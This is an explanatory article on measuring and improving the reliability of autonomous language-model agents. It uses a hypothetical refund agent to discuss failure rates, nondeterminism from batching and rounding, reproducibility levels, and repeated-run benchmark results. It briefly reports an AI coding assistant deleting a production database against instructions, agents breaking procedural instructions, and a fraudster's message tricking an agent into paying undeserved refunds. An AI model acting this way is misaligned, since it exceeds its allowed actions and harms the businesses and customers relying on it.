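# Reliability standards for language models that carry out tasks on their own

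## What does it mean for a language model to fail at a task it performs alone?

A large language model is a program that continues a given text, one fragment at a time. It can also act when connected to tools such as a database, an email account or a payment system. Software around the model reads part of its output as a command, carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then uses the updated text to produce its next command. Such a system is called an agent. The word has no agreed definition, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines it similarly, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions.

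A task is autonomous when its actions take effect without a person approving each one. For example, a hypothetical retailer's agent handles 100,000 refund requests a year. For each one, it reads the customer's account, pays the refund if the policy allows it, and closes the case with a short note to the customer. Salesforce, a business software company, advertises customer service agents that can process refunds "without human intervention".

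An assistant that only drafts reads the same account, proposes a refund of £40 and writes a reply, and an employee reviews both before sending them. If the amount is wrong, the employee spends some time correcting it, and the error affects the customer only if the employee misses it. When the refund agent gets the amount wrong, it sends the money before anyone can check. It then closes the case, which removes it from the queue where a colleague might have noticed the error.

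The same model can work alone or under supervision. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks users to approve every action, but they can turn approvals off. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, according to Claude's own classification. But Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the refund agent does in every case.

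### What counts as a failure

Engineers have measured the reliability of ordinary software for decades. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that their concepts also apply to language models, even though language models' reliability is much harder to measure.

In this vocabulary, a failure is an outcome that does not meet the task's stated requirement, whether or not harm follows. Paying £400 instead of £40 and turning down a valid request are both failures. Other outcomes are failures only if the retailer says so. In Zhao's example, a support service for billing disputes, the specification has to state whether passing the customer on to a human is acceptable. If it always is, an agent could hand all 100,000 cases to humans without ever failing, even though it would be useless.

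The requirement can also cover how the agent does the work. In *MultiVerse*, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) ran agents on simulated copies of 35 commercial services, including a payment service with a refund tool. On tasks with instructions about how to proceed, 30.6% of the failed attempts met the outcome requirements but broke an instruction. The retailer might, for instance, require the agent to check the purchase date before paying a refund. An agent that skips the check but happens to pay the right customer has still failed, although the accounts will look normal at the end of the day.

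Each outcome has to be judged, and software engineers call the procedure for doing so an oracle. Yang and colleagues use a program that inspects the final state of the simulated services, plus three language-model judges for the database changes, the closing message and the instructions. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every check that applies. The judges agreed with human reviewers in 92% to 100% of audited cases, which seems good enough for comparing agents when the best of them succeeds 70% of the time. That level of agreement would be far too low for an agent that fails on 1% of tasks. An oracle that wrongly rejects 2% of good outcomes would put that agent's failure rate at about 3%, even if it caught every real failure.

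Failures also differ in severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, which is far more serious than a formatting error. Failures with similar consequences can therefore be grouped into severity classes, each with its own permitted rate. In Zhao's billing example, the serious class includes materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account data and false reports that a dispute is settled, but not awkward phrasing. For the refund agent, a payment to a stranger's bank account would belong in a stricter class than a clumsy note.

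Payment limits, automatic checks and supervisors can each stop some failures or limit the damage, but some risk will remain whatever the retailer does. This is the residual risk, and someone has to accept it, knowingly or not.

Accuracy, reliability, safety and security are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a fixed set of test questions. Reliability is the probability of working without failure over a stated amount of future use, under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from intolerable harm. Security is protection against deliberate threats. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, point out that a system can be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable. If correct spelling is required, a refund agent that misspells half its notes would be unreliable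 but quite safe. An agent that almost never fails would be reliable but unsafe if one of its rare failures could empty the company's account. Security needs separate evidence because, as Zhao notes, attackers can adapt their inputs to the defences, so ordinary use is a poor guide to what they will try.

### From single failures to a rate

How often an agent fails depends on what people ask of it. The operational profile describes which inputs and conditions occur in real use and how often each occurs. For the refund agent, an input is the whole starting situation: the customer's message, the account, the order and the refund policy in force.

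How often each fault causes a failure matters more than how many faults there are. Zhao cites an old study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, a tenth of the reduction from removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

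For a program that always responds to an input in the same way, the failure probability is simply the combined frequency of the inputs on which it fails. Zhao writes this as a sum in which each input counts as one (failure) or zero (no failure), weighted by how often it occurs. An agent is nondeterministic, meaning that it can give different results when run again on the same input. So the one or zero has to become a probability:

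p = Σ P(x) × q(x), summed over all inputs x

Here P(x) is the share of real use that input x makes up. The per-input failure probability, q(x), is the chance that the agent fails on x over repeated runs. The result, p, is the failure probability per task: the chance that a task drawn at random from real use ends in failure. With invented numbers for the refund agent, and the same q for every input of a given kind, the sum might look like this:

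| Kind of request | Share of requests | Failure probability per input | Contribution to p | Expected failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, single item | 90% | 0.2% | 0.18% | 180 |
| Partial refund, several items | 9% | 3% | 0.27% | 270 |
| Order in a foreign currency | 1% | 55% | 0.55% | 550 |
| All requests | 100% | | 1.00% | 1,000 |

More than half the failures come from 1% of requests. If the retailer starts selling abroad and foreign-currency orders grow to 3% of requests, replacing simple ones, p rises to about 2.1% even though the agent hasn't changed.

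A model's measured score also depends on the mix of questions. Zhao reports an evaluation by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues in which OpenAI's older model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Users who took 80% of their questions from the easier set would see about 84% correct answers, compared with about 62% if they took only 20% from it.

Multiplying p by 100,000 gives the expected number of failures in a year, whether or not the cases affect one another. If they do, the actual number can vary more from year to year. For example, a single wrong entry in the refund policy could make hundreds of cases fail in an afternoon. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their model to tasks that start afresh, and say that agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools need a different model.

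### Two agents with the same average

Very different agents can have the same p. Suppose Agent A always fails on certain inputs, which make up 1% of real use, and never fails on the rest, while Agent B fails on 1% of runs on every input. The sum is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 for Agent A and 1 × 0.01 for Agent B, which is 1% in both cases, so each will fail about 1,000 times in 100,000 requests. If every request is a fresh draw from the operational profile and the agent handles it only once, we can't distinguish the two by counting failures, however many requests we observe. Rabanser and colleagues make the same criticism of accuracy scores in general, since an agent that fails consistently on particular inputs can get the same score as one that fails at random.

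Repeating the test distinguishes the two agents. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 sample requests through each agent, and each fails on ten. The tester then runs all 1,000 again. Agent A fails on the same ten requests and no others. Agent B will probably pass all ten that it failed before (the chance is 0.99 to the tenth power, about 90%) and fail on about ten of the 990 it had passed. Agent A's failures are reproducible, meaning that they recur on most or all runs of the same input under the same conditions. Agent B's failures are random, meaning that they occur on a small share of runs and nobody can tie them to particular inputs.

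A single pass is much stronger evidence of reliability for Agent A than for Agent B. Once Agent A has handled a request correctly, it will keep doing so as long as nothing around it changes. Agent B still has a 1% chance of failing each time it repeats a request it has handled correctly, so over 100 runs it has a 63% chance of failing at least once. A tester who sees one pass does not know which agent produced it, and working out how many runs would be enough to tell requires statistics.

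Customers would notice the difference too. If a request is among the 1% that Agent A gets wrong, it will fail every time the customer tries it, whereas a second attempt with Agent B would almost certainly work, provided the first did nothing irreversible.

When failures are rare, even a measure designed to capture consistency gives Agents A and B similar scores. Rabanser and colleagues take the success rate on each task, double it, subtract one, square the result and average over tasks. With enough runs, Agent A scores 1 and Agent B scores 0.96. An agent that failed every task on every run would also score 1.

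Less extreme pairs exist among real models. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 aircraft emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit, with three runs per task. Qwen3.7-max and gemini-3.5-flash had almost the same overall success rate, 58.9% and 59.4%. But qwen3.7-max succeeded on all three runs for 50.7% of the tasks, compared with 42.5% for gemini-3.5-flash.

### Reproducible to what degree?

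Agents A and B are extremes, and real agents mostly fall somewhere between them. *τ-bench* (2024), an early test of customer service agents, ran each of its retail tasks at least 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and found success rates spread widely between the extremes. An input on which an agent fails 30% of the time fits neither definition. The agent fails too often for the failure to be a rare accident, but a developer who tries to reproduce it will usually see the agent succeed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to "flaky" tests in conventional software, which pass and then fail with no change to the program, and adds that developers may be unable to tell a real defect from an accident of sampling.

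Running a model only a few times on a task makes its results look less varied than they are. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) examined 2,286 combinations of a model and a task, with three runs each, using models from 2025. All three runs failed in 65.0% of the combinations, all three succeeded in 12.5%, and the results were mixed in 22.5%. Many of the 65.0% are surely reproducible failures, but some may not be, because an agent that fails on a task 80% of the time has a 51% chance of failing three times in a row.

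Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the degree directly in *MortarBench*. They asked models each question about mortgage applications twice, with a different set of documents each time. They then divided the error rate on the second answer when the first was wrong by the error rate when the first was right. A ratio of 1 would mean that the errors were independent, as Agent B's are. Agent A, tested twice on the same inputs, would have an infinite ratio. The models' ratios ranged from 3.0 to 10.7, and Toles and colleagues conclude that the overwhelming majority of errors stem from consistent false beliefs rather than chance.

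That conclusion seems stronger than the ratio supports. A model that errs 60% of the time on a fifth of the questions and 5% of the time on the others would have a ratio of about 4.5, even though there is no question it always gets wrong. The result does show that errors concentrate on particular questions, so Agent B describes these models poorly.

An agent's measured failure rate also depends on what counts as the same input. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of one older model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Suppose customers word a certain refund request in ten equally common ways, and the agent always fails on three of them. The failure rate is then 100% for a tester who repeats one of those three wordings exactly, and 30% for a tester who varies the wording as customers do.

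*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a refund and support agent that might respond to the same message with a clarifying question on one run and a handover to a human on another. Part of the variation comes from random draws in the model's choice of words, and part from live data and shared servers. Fixing all of these conditions, including the state of the random-number generator, would make the run repeat exactly, so even Agent B's failures would be reproducible. Calling a failure reproducible therefore means little without specifying which conditions stay fixed and on what share of runs the failure returns.

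Anyone who wants to deploy the refund agent therefore has to ask why its runs differ, how well current agents repeat their successes, what failure rate to permit, and what evidence would show that the agent meets it. They also have to ask how much automatic checks and human supervisors can reduce the remaining risk. The strictest proposal would rule out any system with a reproducible failure, which would exclude Agent A and admit Agent B, although each fails 1,000 times a year.

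## Why does the same model give different results on the same task, and should it be made to repeat itself?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software running the model then usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same refund request can diverge at any of these draws.

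A setting called temperature, T, controls how much chance enters. Softmax gives token i, with score zᵢ, the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T), summed over all tokens j

Suppose the refund agent's next token determines whether it pays or hands the case to a human. The token for paying scores 2 points higher than the token for handing off, and no other token has a realistic chance. At a temperature of 1, the agent pays on 88% of runs. At 0.5, it pays on 98%. At zero, the software takes the highest-scoring token, so the agent should always pay.

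The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Fixing the seed therefore repeats the draws, but an exact repeat also requires other conditions to stay the same.

Customers who use a model on the provider's servers can't always switch off its randomness. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models took an economics exam, found that the temperature setting had no effect on OpenAI's reasoning models. According to DeepSeek's documentation, the setting has no effect on its reasoning model either. When the experimenter sent DeepSeek's R1 the same problem twice at temperature zero, it gave the same correct answer both times, but the derivations differed and the reasoning token counts were about 13% apart.

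### Why temperature zero is not enough

Outputs vary even where the temperature setting works. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 24% of exact repeats at temperature zero gave distinct outputs with GPT-4o mini, a small older model from OpenAI, and about 9% did with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The differences start with rounding, because computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition. For example, a computer that keeps three digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A model adds long lists of numbers at every step, so the order of addition slightly changes its scores.

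Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got exactly the same result each time. Its *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) showed that many engineers had been mostly wrong to assume that the order varied because a GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable sequence.

A server handles requests from many customers together in a batch to use the hardware more fully, and the size of the batch varies. The kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the GPU, split up long sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. The refund agent's request can therefore go through a different sequence of additions at a busy hour than at a quiet one. The number of other requests affects the rounding, but their text does not mix with the agent's.

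To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the large open model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

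Batching may not be the only reason a model's output varies on a single GPU. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found that one model gave different outputs for the same prompt even when that prompt was alone in the batch. They traced this to a default software component on NVIDIA's H100 processor. At the 280th step, one token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, so a different token ranked first. The variation disappeared when they disabled the component.

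A change that small matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities varied when they ran four open models 50 times on the same questions while changing the other questions in the batch. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied most, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The pattern was much the same on four kinds of processor and for models of very different sizes. Larger batches increased the variation.

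Softmax explains the pattern. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first depends on the difference d between their scores:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), so a small change in d changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much

If rounding adds 0.1 to the difference between the model's scores for two actions, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, but 99% becomes only 99.1%. A model that gives an action a probability close to 1 will therefore take it on almost any server, whether the action is right or wrong.

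Longer outputs have more chances for a near tie between possible next tokens, and one changed token usually changes almost everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared answers from a busy server with answers the same model had produced one at a time. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, but after the first difference most pairs had almost nothing in common.

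For an agent, a change in the model's output matters when it changes what the agent does. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that required the model to call a tool, and changing the batch altered the call in two of them. That is about 1%, although with only two cases the true share could plausibly be from 0.1% to 4%. An altered call is not necessarily a failure, since the agent might look up the order before the account instead of after it.

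### Changes in hardware, model and surroundings

Many models are too large for one GPU, so engineers split each layer's weights across several, a method called tensor parallelism. Each GPU computes part of a sum, and the system then adds the parts together. Moving from two GPUs to eight changes the order of addition, and batch-invariant kernels don't correct for this.

In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), Zhang, Ding and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics problems with fixed seeds, using 12 combinations of GPU count and batch size. Each combination produced a different output. Batch-invariant kernels, whose results don't depend on batch size, reduced the 12 distinct outputs to about eight. All 12 combinations agreed only when the GPUs also combined their partial results in one fixed branching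 order. Changing the number of GPUs alone changed the model's accuracy by more than 4%.

Cloud companies may also replace a model with a new version under the same name without announcing it, as Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic CHAOS*. Such an update is more serious than rounding because it can change the probabilities themselves, including those close to 1. The refund agent could start failing on a kind of request it had always handled correctly.

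What the model reads can also change between runs. Hydari and Iqbal list live databases, web pages, retrieved documents, the time of day and timeouts among the sources of variation, and fixing the seed controls none of them. The refund agent even changes its own input. Once it has paid a refund, the account shows the payment, so rerunning the case on the live system gives the agent different information. A fair repeat needs a copy of the account as it was before the first run.

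### What identical output costs

The first batch-invariant kernels were slower than the standard ones. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with the standard kernels and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant ones. An improved version of the batch-invariant kernels cut the time to 42 seconds.

Other groups have since reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, that slows it by about 34% on average. LMSYS still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

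Gond and colleagues objected that one request that needs determinism slows the whole batch. When one of 11 requests needed it, SGLang's output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens the fast way and then recomputes them in blocks of fixed size, so that it always adds numbers in the same order. If a recomputed token differs from the original, LLM-42 goes back to that point and continues from the recomputed one. It checks only the requests that need determinism, and the same batch ran at 911 tokens a second.

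*MarginGate* (2026) goes further and checks only the tokens where the leading candidates are nearly tied, which is where Fu and colleagues found the variation. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads every batch to one fixed size, which wastes computation when the server has few requests. In a test by Qi and colleagues with four requests at a time, their version of this method took about three times as long as ordinary serving. Their own method, BlockLock, fixes the shape of the computation around the request that needs protection.

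| Method | Extra time over ordinary serving | What can change without changing the output |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines Lab | 62% (112% before improvement) | Batch size |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, LMSYS | 34% on average | Batch size |
| Fixed order across GPUs, Zhang and colleagues | 22% to 63% | Batch size and number of GPUs |
| LLM-42, Gond and colleagues | 2% when 1 of 11 requests needs it | Other requests in the batch |
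| BlockLock in the vLLM serving program, Qi and colleagues | 5% to 7% | Other requests in the batch, if its size stays fixed |

These figures come from different models, processors and workloads, so the ranking is only rough. Methods with less overhead also tend to have weaker guarantees. BlockLock's guarantee ends when the operator changes the batch size or GPU type. In the same tests, vLLM's batch-invariant mode still more than doubled the running time.

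Even so, cost alone no longer seems a good reason not to make a model repeat itself. If the refund agent's computing cost 10p a case, or £10,000 a year, a 34% slowdown would add about £3,400 a year. Some developers now build in repeatability from the start. According to *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026), DeepSeek gave its V4 model batch-invariant kernels to help with debugging and to keep later training consistent. But a retailer that rents its model can't make this choice, because it doesn't run the servers.

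### A repeatable system repeats its errors

If the retailer could make Agent B, whose failures are random, perfectly repeatable by fixing the seed, each request would always have the same outcome. Agent B would then behave like Agent A, failing every time on about 1% of requests, and the total number of failures would stay the same.

Setting the temperature to zero can raise or lower the failure rate. Suppose the outcome of a request depends on whether the model picks the right one of two tokens. If the right token has a probability of 60%, sampling fails on 40% of runs and temperature zero never fails. At 40%, sampling fails on 60% of runs and temperature zero always fails. The setting pushes the failure probability for each input towards 0 or 1, and only testing can show whether the average improves.

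Repeatability also covers only identical requests, and an agent can succeed with one wording of a request and fail with another. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, small changes to the input at temperature zero raised the share of distinct outputs from 24% to 57% for GPT-4o mini, and from 9% to 27% for Llama. Many of these differences may be harmless rewordings, but Joshi and colleagues found that models that looked perfectly reliable on a standard prompt failed substantially more often on paraphrased or reordered versions of it.

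High repeatability can be a symptom of a fault. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs of agents on invented compliance and data-repair cases. One model made the same decision in all eight runs of each of the 50 compliance cases. It never called a tool, so it decided whether to escalate suspicious transactions without looking anything up. The test software also filled in a default decision whenever it could not find one in a model's reply, so some of the agreement may have come from the default.

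### Is the variation worth keeping?

Joshi and colleagues reject determinism as a goal. They argue that a language model represents a range of possible answers and that reducing the range to one hides the model's uncertainty. In their experiments, single deterministic runs understated both what models could do and how easily they failed. Rare dangerous outputs appeared only with repeated sampling and varied prompts. Methods that sample several lines of reasoning and take a vote also worked much worse without the sampling.

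This is a good argument against testing an agent once at temperature zero, but a much weaker one against making runs repeatable. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a separate seed for each request at any temperature, so a tester can sample 1,000 varied runs, find, say, three that paid the wrong customer, and replay exactly those three. The voting methods would work in the same way.

In live use, whether variation is acceptable depends on what varies. The refund agent can word its notes differently each time without causing problems. But there is normally one correct amount to refund, and if the amount varies, two customers with the same claim are treated differently, which would be hard to defend to either of them.

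Joshi and colleagues argue more convincingly that determinism helps abusers by making an exploit work reliably once someone has found it. A fraudster who discovered a message that extracts an undeserved refund could send it from many accounts. If the message worked on only 1% of runs, the fraudster would need 100 attempts on average, and the retailer might notice. This protection is weak because messages cost almost nothing to send. A retailer that runs its own model could still keep the protection by drawing a new secret seed for each case and storing it, so that outsiders can't predict the result but its engineers can repeat it.

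### Four levels of reproducibility

"Reproducible" can mean several things, so a buyer should say which one it wants. The strictest requirement is identical output, token for token, which Joshi and colleagues call bitwise determinism. They distinguish it from a stable distribution of outputs and from stable meaning. For an agent that acts, it seems more useful to require the same final state, a stable success rate, or a record complete enough to reconstruct what happened.

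Two runs reach the same final state if the right account receives the same amount and the case ends with the same status, however the agent gets there. The definition also has to include side effects. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, a record with a negative trade price, the agent decided on quarantine in all three runs, but only one run recorded a call to alert a human, and a missing alert probably matters. Across the 50 data-repair cases, the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, repeated its decision on 84% and its sequence of tools on only 26%. Some differences in sequence may be harmless, such as looking up an order before an account.

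Requiring a stable success rate allows individual runs to differ, as long as the probability of failure per task stays at the level the retailer accepted. Agent B meets this requirement even though no one can predict which of its runs will fail. An agent may not meet it if its provider has replaced the model without notice, even if the new model always gives the same output for the same input.

The last requirement is being able to reconstruct what the agent did. An investigator can trace how a £400 refund happened from a stored transcript of what the agent read, which tools it called with what arguments, and what they returned, whether or not the agent would issue the refund again. Determinism helps only if someone has also saved the inputs, and a full transcript usually makes a rerun unnecessary.

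Records are easy to get wrong. The logs that Khatchadourian analysed showed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models when the software had sent no temperature. For cases in which the decision changed between runs, which an investigator would most want to see, the software had rewritten the logs with empty lists of tool results. Khatchadourian recommends storing the settings actually sent, keeping each retry separate from the previous attempt, and saving the content itself, because a digital fingerprint can show that a value changed but not what it was.

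### Which purpose needs which level

Debugging benefits most from identical output. An engineer who can replay a failure exactly can change one thing and see whether the failure disappears. An exact replay also requires the tools to return the same results. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls the real tools again, from a controlled replay against frozen data. He warns that saved replies are not enough if the agent sends a tool a new request on the second run.

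Gond and colleagues include safety audits among the tasks that need bit-level reproducibility. That may be right when an auditor wants to check a test result by repeating it. It seems too strict for an audit of last year's refunds, because the auditor needs to know what the agent did and whether the policy allowed it, and can learn both from the record. The retailer also needs the record for disputes, whether or not the law requires it to keep one. If a customer says that the agent promised £400, running today's model on the old message won't prove what the agent wrote in March, though repeated runs could still show whether similar customers are at risk.

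Certification, a formal judgement that the agent is good enough to deploy, depends on the success rate. Identical output would make the tests easier to check, but a certifier could establish that Agent B fails on 1% of tasks without ever seeing the same run twice. The certifier does need a fixed version, because evidence from testing one version may not apply to its replacement.

| Purpose | Main requirement | What a customer of a hosted model can obtain |
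|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Identical output, with frozen tool replies | Frozen tool replies and many repeated runs, but usually no guarantee of identical output |
| Audit | A complete record, plus the final state | Both, for everything that passes through the customer's own systems |
| Dispute | A complete record | The same, if the customer saved it at the time |
| Certification | A stable success rate on a fixed version | A measured rate, and a fixed version where the provider offers one |

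Providers don't disclose or guarantee everything needed to repeat a run. Joshi and colleagues report that OpenAI has offered a seed and a code that helps customers notice changes to its systems, but has promised only "mostly consistent" results. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) records the time, the model name requested, the name returned and the settings sent for its calls to several companies' models in September 2026, but has to list the providers' default sampling settings as unknown. For one model, both names were "mistral-large-latest", which doesn't identify a particular version.

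Where a provider offers dated or numbered versions, the retailer can name one in every request, a practice called version pinning. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning agents, pinned versions where possible, ran the methods it compared on the same day, and repeated each trial with three seeds. Pinning keeps the model's weights fixed for as long as the provider supports that version, but the provider can still change its kernels, batches and hardware. To detect a change that matters, the retailer would have to rerun a fixed set of test cases periodically and compare the failure rates.

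The retailer has the most control over the final state, because it owns the payment system. Ordinary software can calculate the refund amount from the order and reject a second refund for the same item, whatever tokens the model produces. If the retailer also needs identical output, the realistic option is to run a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, where it can keep the version, kernels and seeds fixed, though the model will take longer to run.

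## How reliably do current agents repeat their successes?

Testers usually report an agent's average success rate over a set of tasks, which can't tell Agent A from Agent B. If they run each task several times, they can also work out pass^k, the chance that the agent succeeds at the same task on all of k runs. A similar-sounding measure, pass@k, is the chance that it succeeds on at least one of them. If pᵢ is the agent's success rate on task i, then

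pass^k = average of pᵢᵏ over all tasks

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all tasks

Pass@k suits work in which someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. The refund agent sends the money on its first attempt, so pass^k is more relevant.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 43%, which is 0.9 to the eighth power. An agent that instead always succeeds on half the tasks and 80% of the time on the other half also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 58%.

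| Success rate on each task | Average | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% | over 99.9% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 90% | 58% | over 99.9% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when the agent is equally likely to succeed at every task and highest when it always succeeds at some tasks and never at the others. If eight customers send the same request, pass^8 is the chance that all eight get the right result. The next eight requests, however, are separate draws from the operational profile, and the chance that all of them succeed is 43% in every row of the table.

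Testers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds on c of n runs of a task, the estimate is the share of possible selections of k runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs and k = 2, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average. Since k can't exceed n, five runs per task are too few to estimate pass^8 directly.

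### Testing 15 models more than once

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University conducted the broadest test of repeated runs. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. People typically answer over 90% of them correctly. The second comes from τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings or pays refunds in a database. An attempt succeeds only if the database ends in the correct state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the other 26.

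The published protocol specifies five runs per task, at temperature zero where the model allows it. The team also had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways, using typos, abbreviations and half-sentences like those of real users. In further runs, they changed the format of data and tool interfaces, for example by writing 2:00 PM instead of 14:00, and made tool calls fail with 20% probability. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the records for broken rules.

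From these runs they calculated twelve measures in four groups, which they call dimensions. Consistency covers whether repeated runs agree, robustness whether the agent copes with changed conditions, predictability whether its confidence matches its results, and safety how often it breaks rules and how badly. The main formulas are simple:

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2 × success rate − 1)² for each task, averaged over tasks |
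| Consistency | Cost and effort | Falls as time, cost or number of calls varies more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults, formats or wording | Success rate under the change ÷ ordinary success rate, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate, among attempts with similar confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
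| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Combined | 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations |

The remaining measures compare which actions the agent takes and in what order. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

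### What the repeated runs show

The team publishes its scores on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Outcome consistency, averaged over both benchmarks, ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. These numbers are hard to interpret on their own, but the more detailed results for single models let readers infer how the runs turned out.

On *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, one of the tracker's pages, the model has a success rate of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829. Five runs of 26 tasks would make 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives 79.5%. However, 62 out of 78 does, so the figures apparently come from three runs per task instead of five. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 1/9 and any other task scores 1. A score of 0.829 therefore means that five of the 26 tasks had mixed results. The same arithmetic fits the pages for GPT-5.2 and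 Claude 3 Haiku:

| Model and release | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Passed all three runs | Mixed | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1 to 3 tasks | 7 tasks | 16 to 18 tasks |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 12 or 13 tasks | 6 tasks | 7 or 8 tasks |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 18 or 19 tasks | 5 tasks | 2 or 3 tasks |

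GPT-5.5's pass^3 is therefore 69% or 73%, and its pass@3 is 88% or 92%. It succeeds all three times on most tasks that it solves at least once, but the two rates still differ by about 20 percentage points.

Over two years, the number of tasks that failed every time fell from at least 16 to at most three, while the number with mixed results fell only from seven to five. A larger share of the remaining failures is therefore intermittent. Claude 3 Haiku failed 62 attempts, of which between 8 and 14 were on tasks that it passed on another run. GPT-5.5 failed only 16, of which between 7 and 10 were on such tasks. These are small numbers from a single benchmark, but they suggest that repeatable failures have been easier to remove than intermittent ones.

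The agents are less consistent on GAIA, where there are many routes to an answer. GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 62.8% there, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model, and an outcome consistency of 0.60, according to the university's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. It must therefore have succeeded on some runs and failed on others for at least about 40% of the questions. Other agents were more consistent, and the most accurate one, with a success rate of 79.2%, scored 0.84. Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and that the amount of work they put into the same question varied a lot.

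### Rewording, faults and broken rules

Rewording the task affected some agents much more than others. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 scored 0.872 for prompt robustness, so its success rate fell from 60.3% to about 53% when the customer's request was reworded without changing its meaning. GPT-5.5's success rate did not fall. On GAIA, the scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, and the agent with the best overall reliability score kept only 77% of its success rate. A retailer can't choose how its customers write, so sensitivity to wording seems more important than the differences between identical runs.

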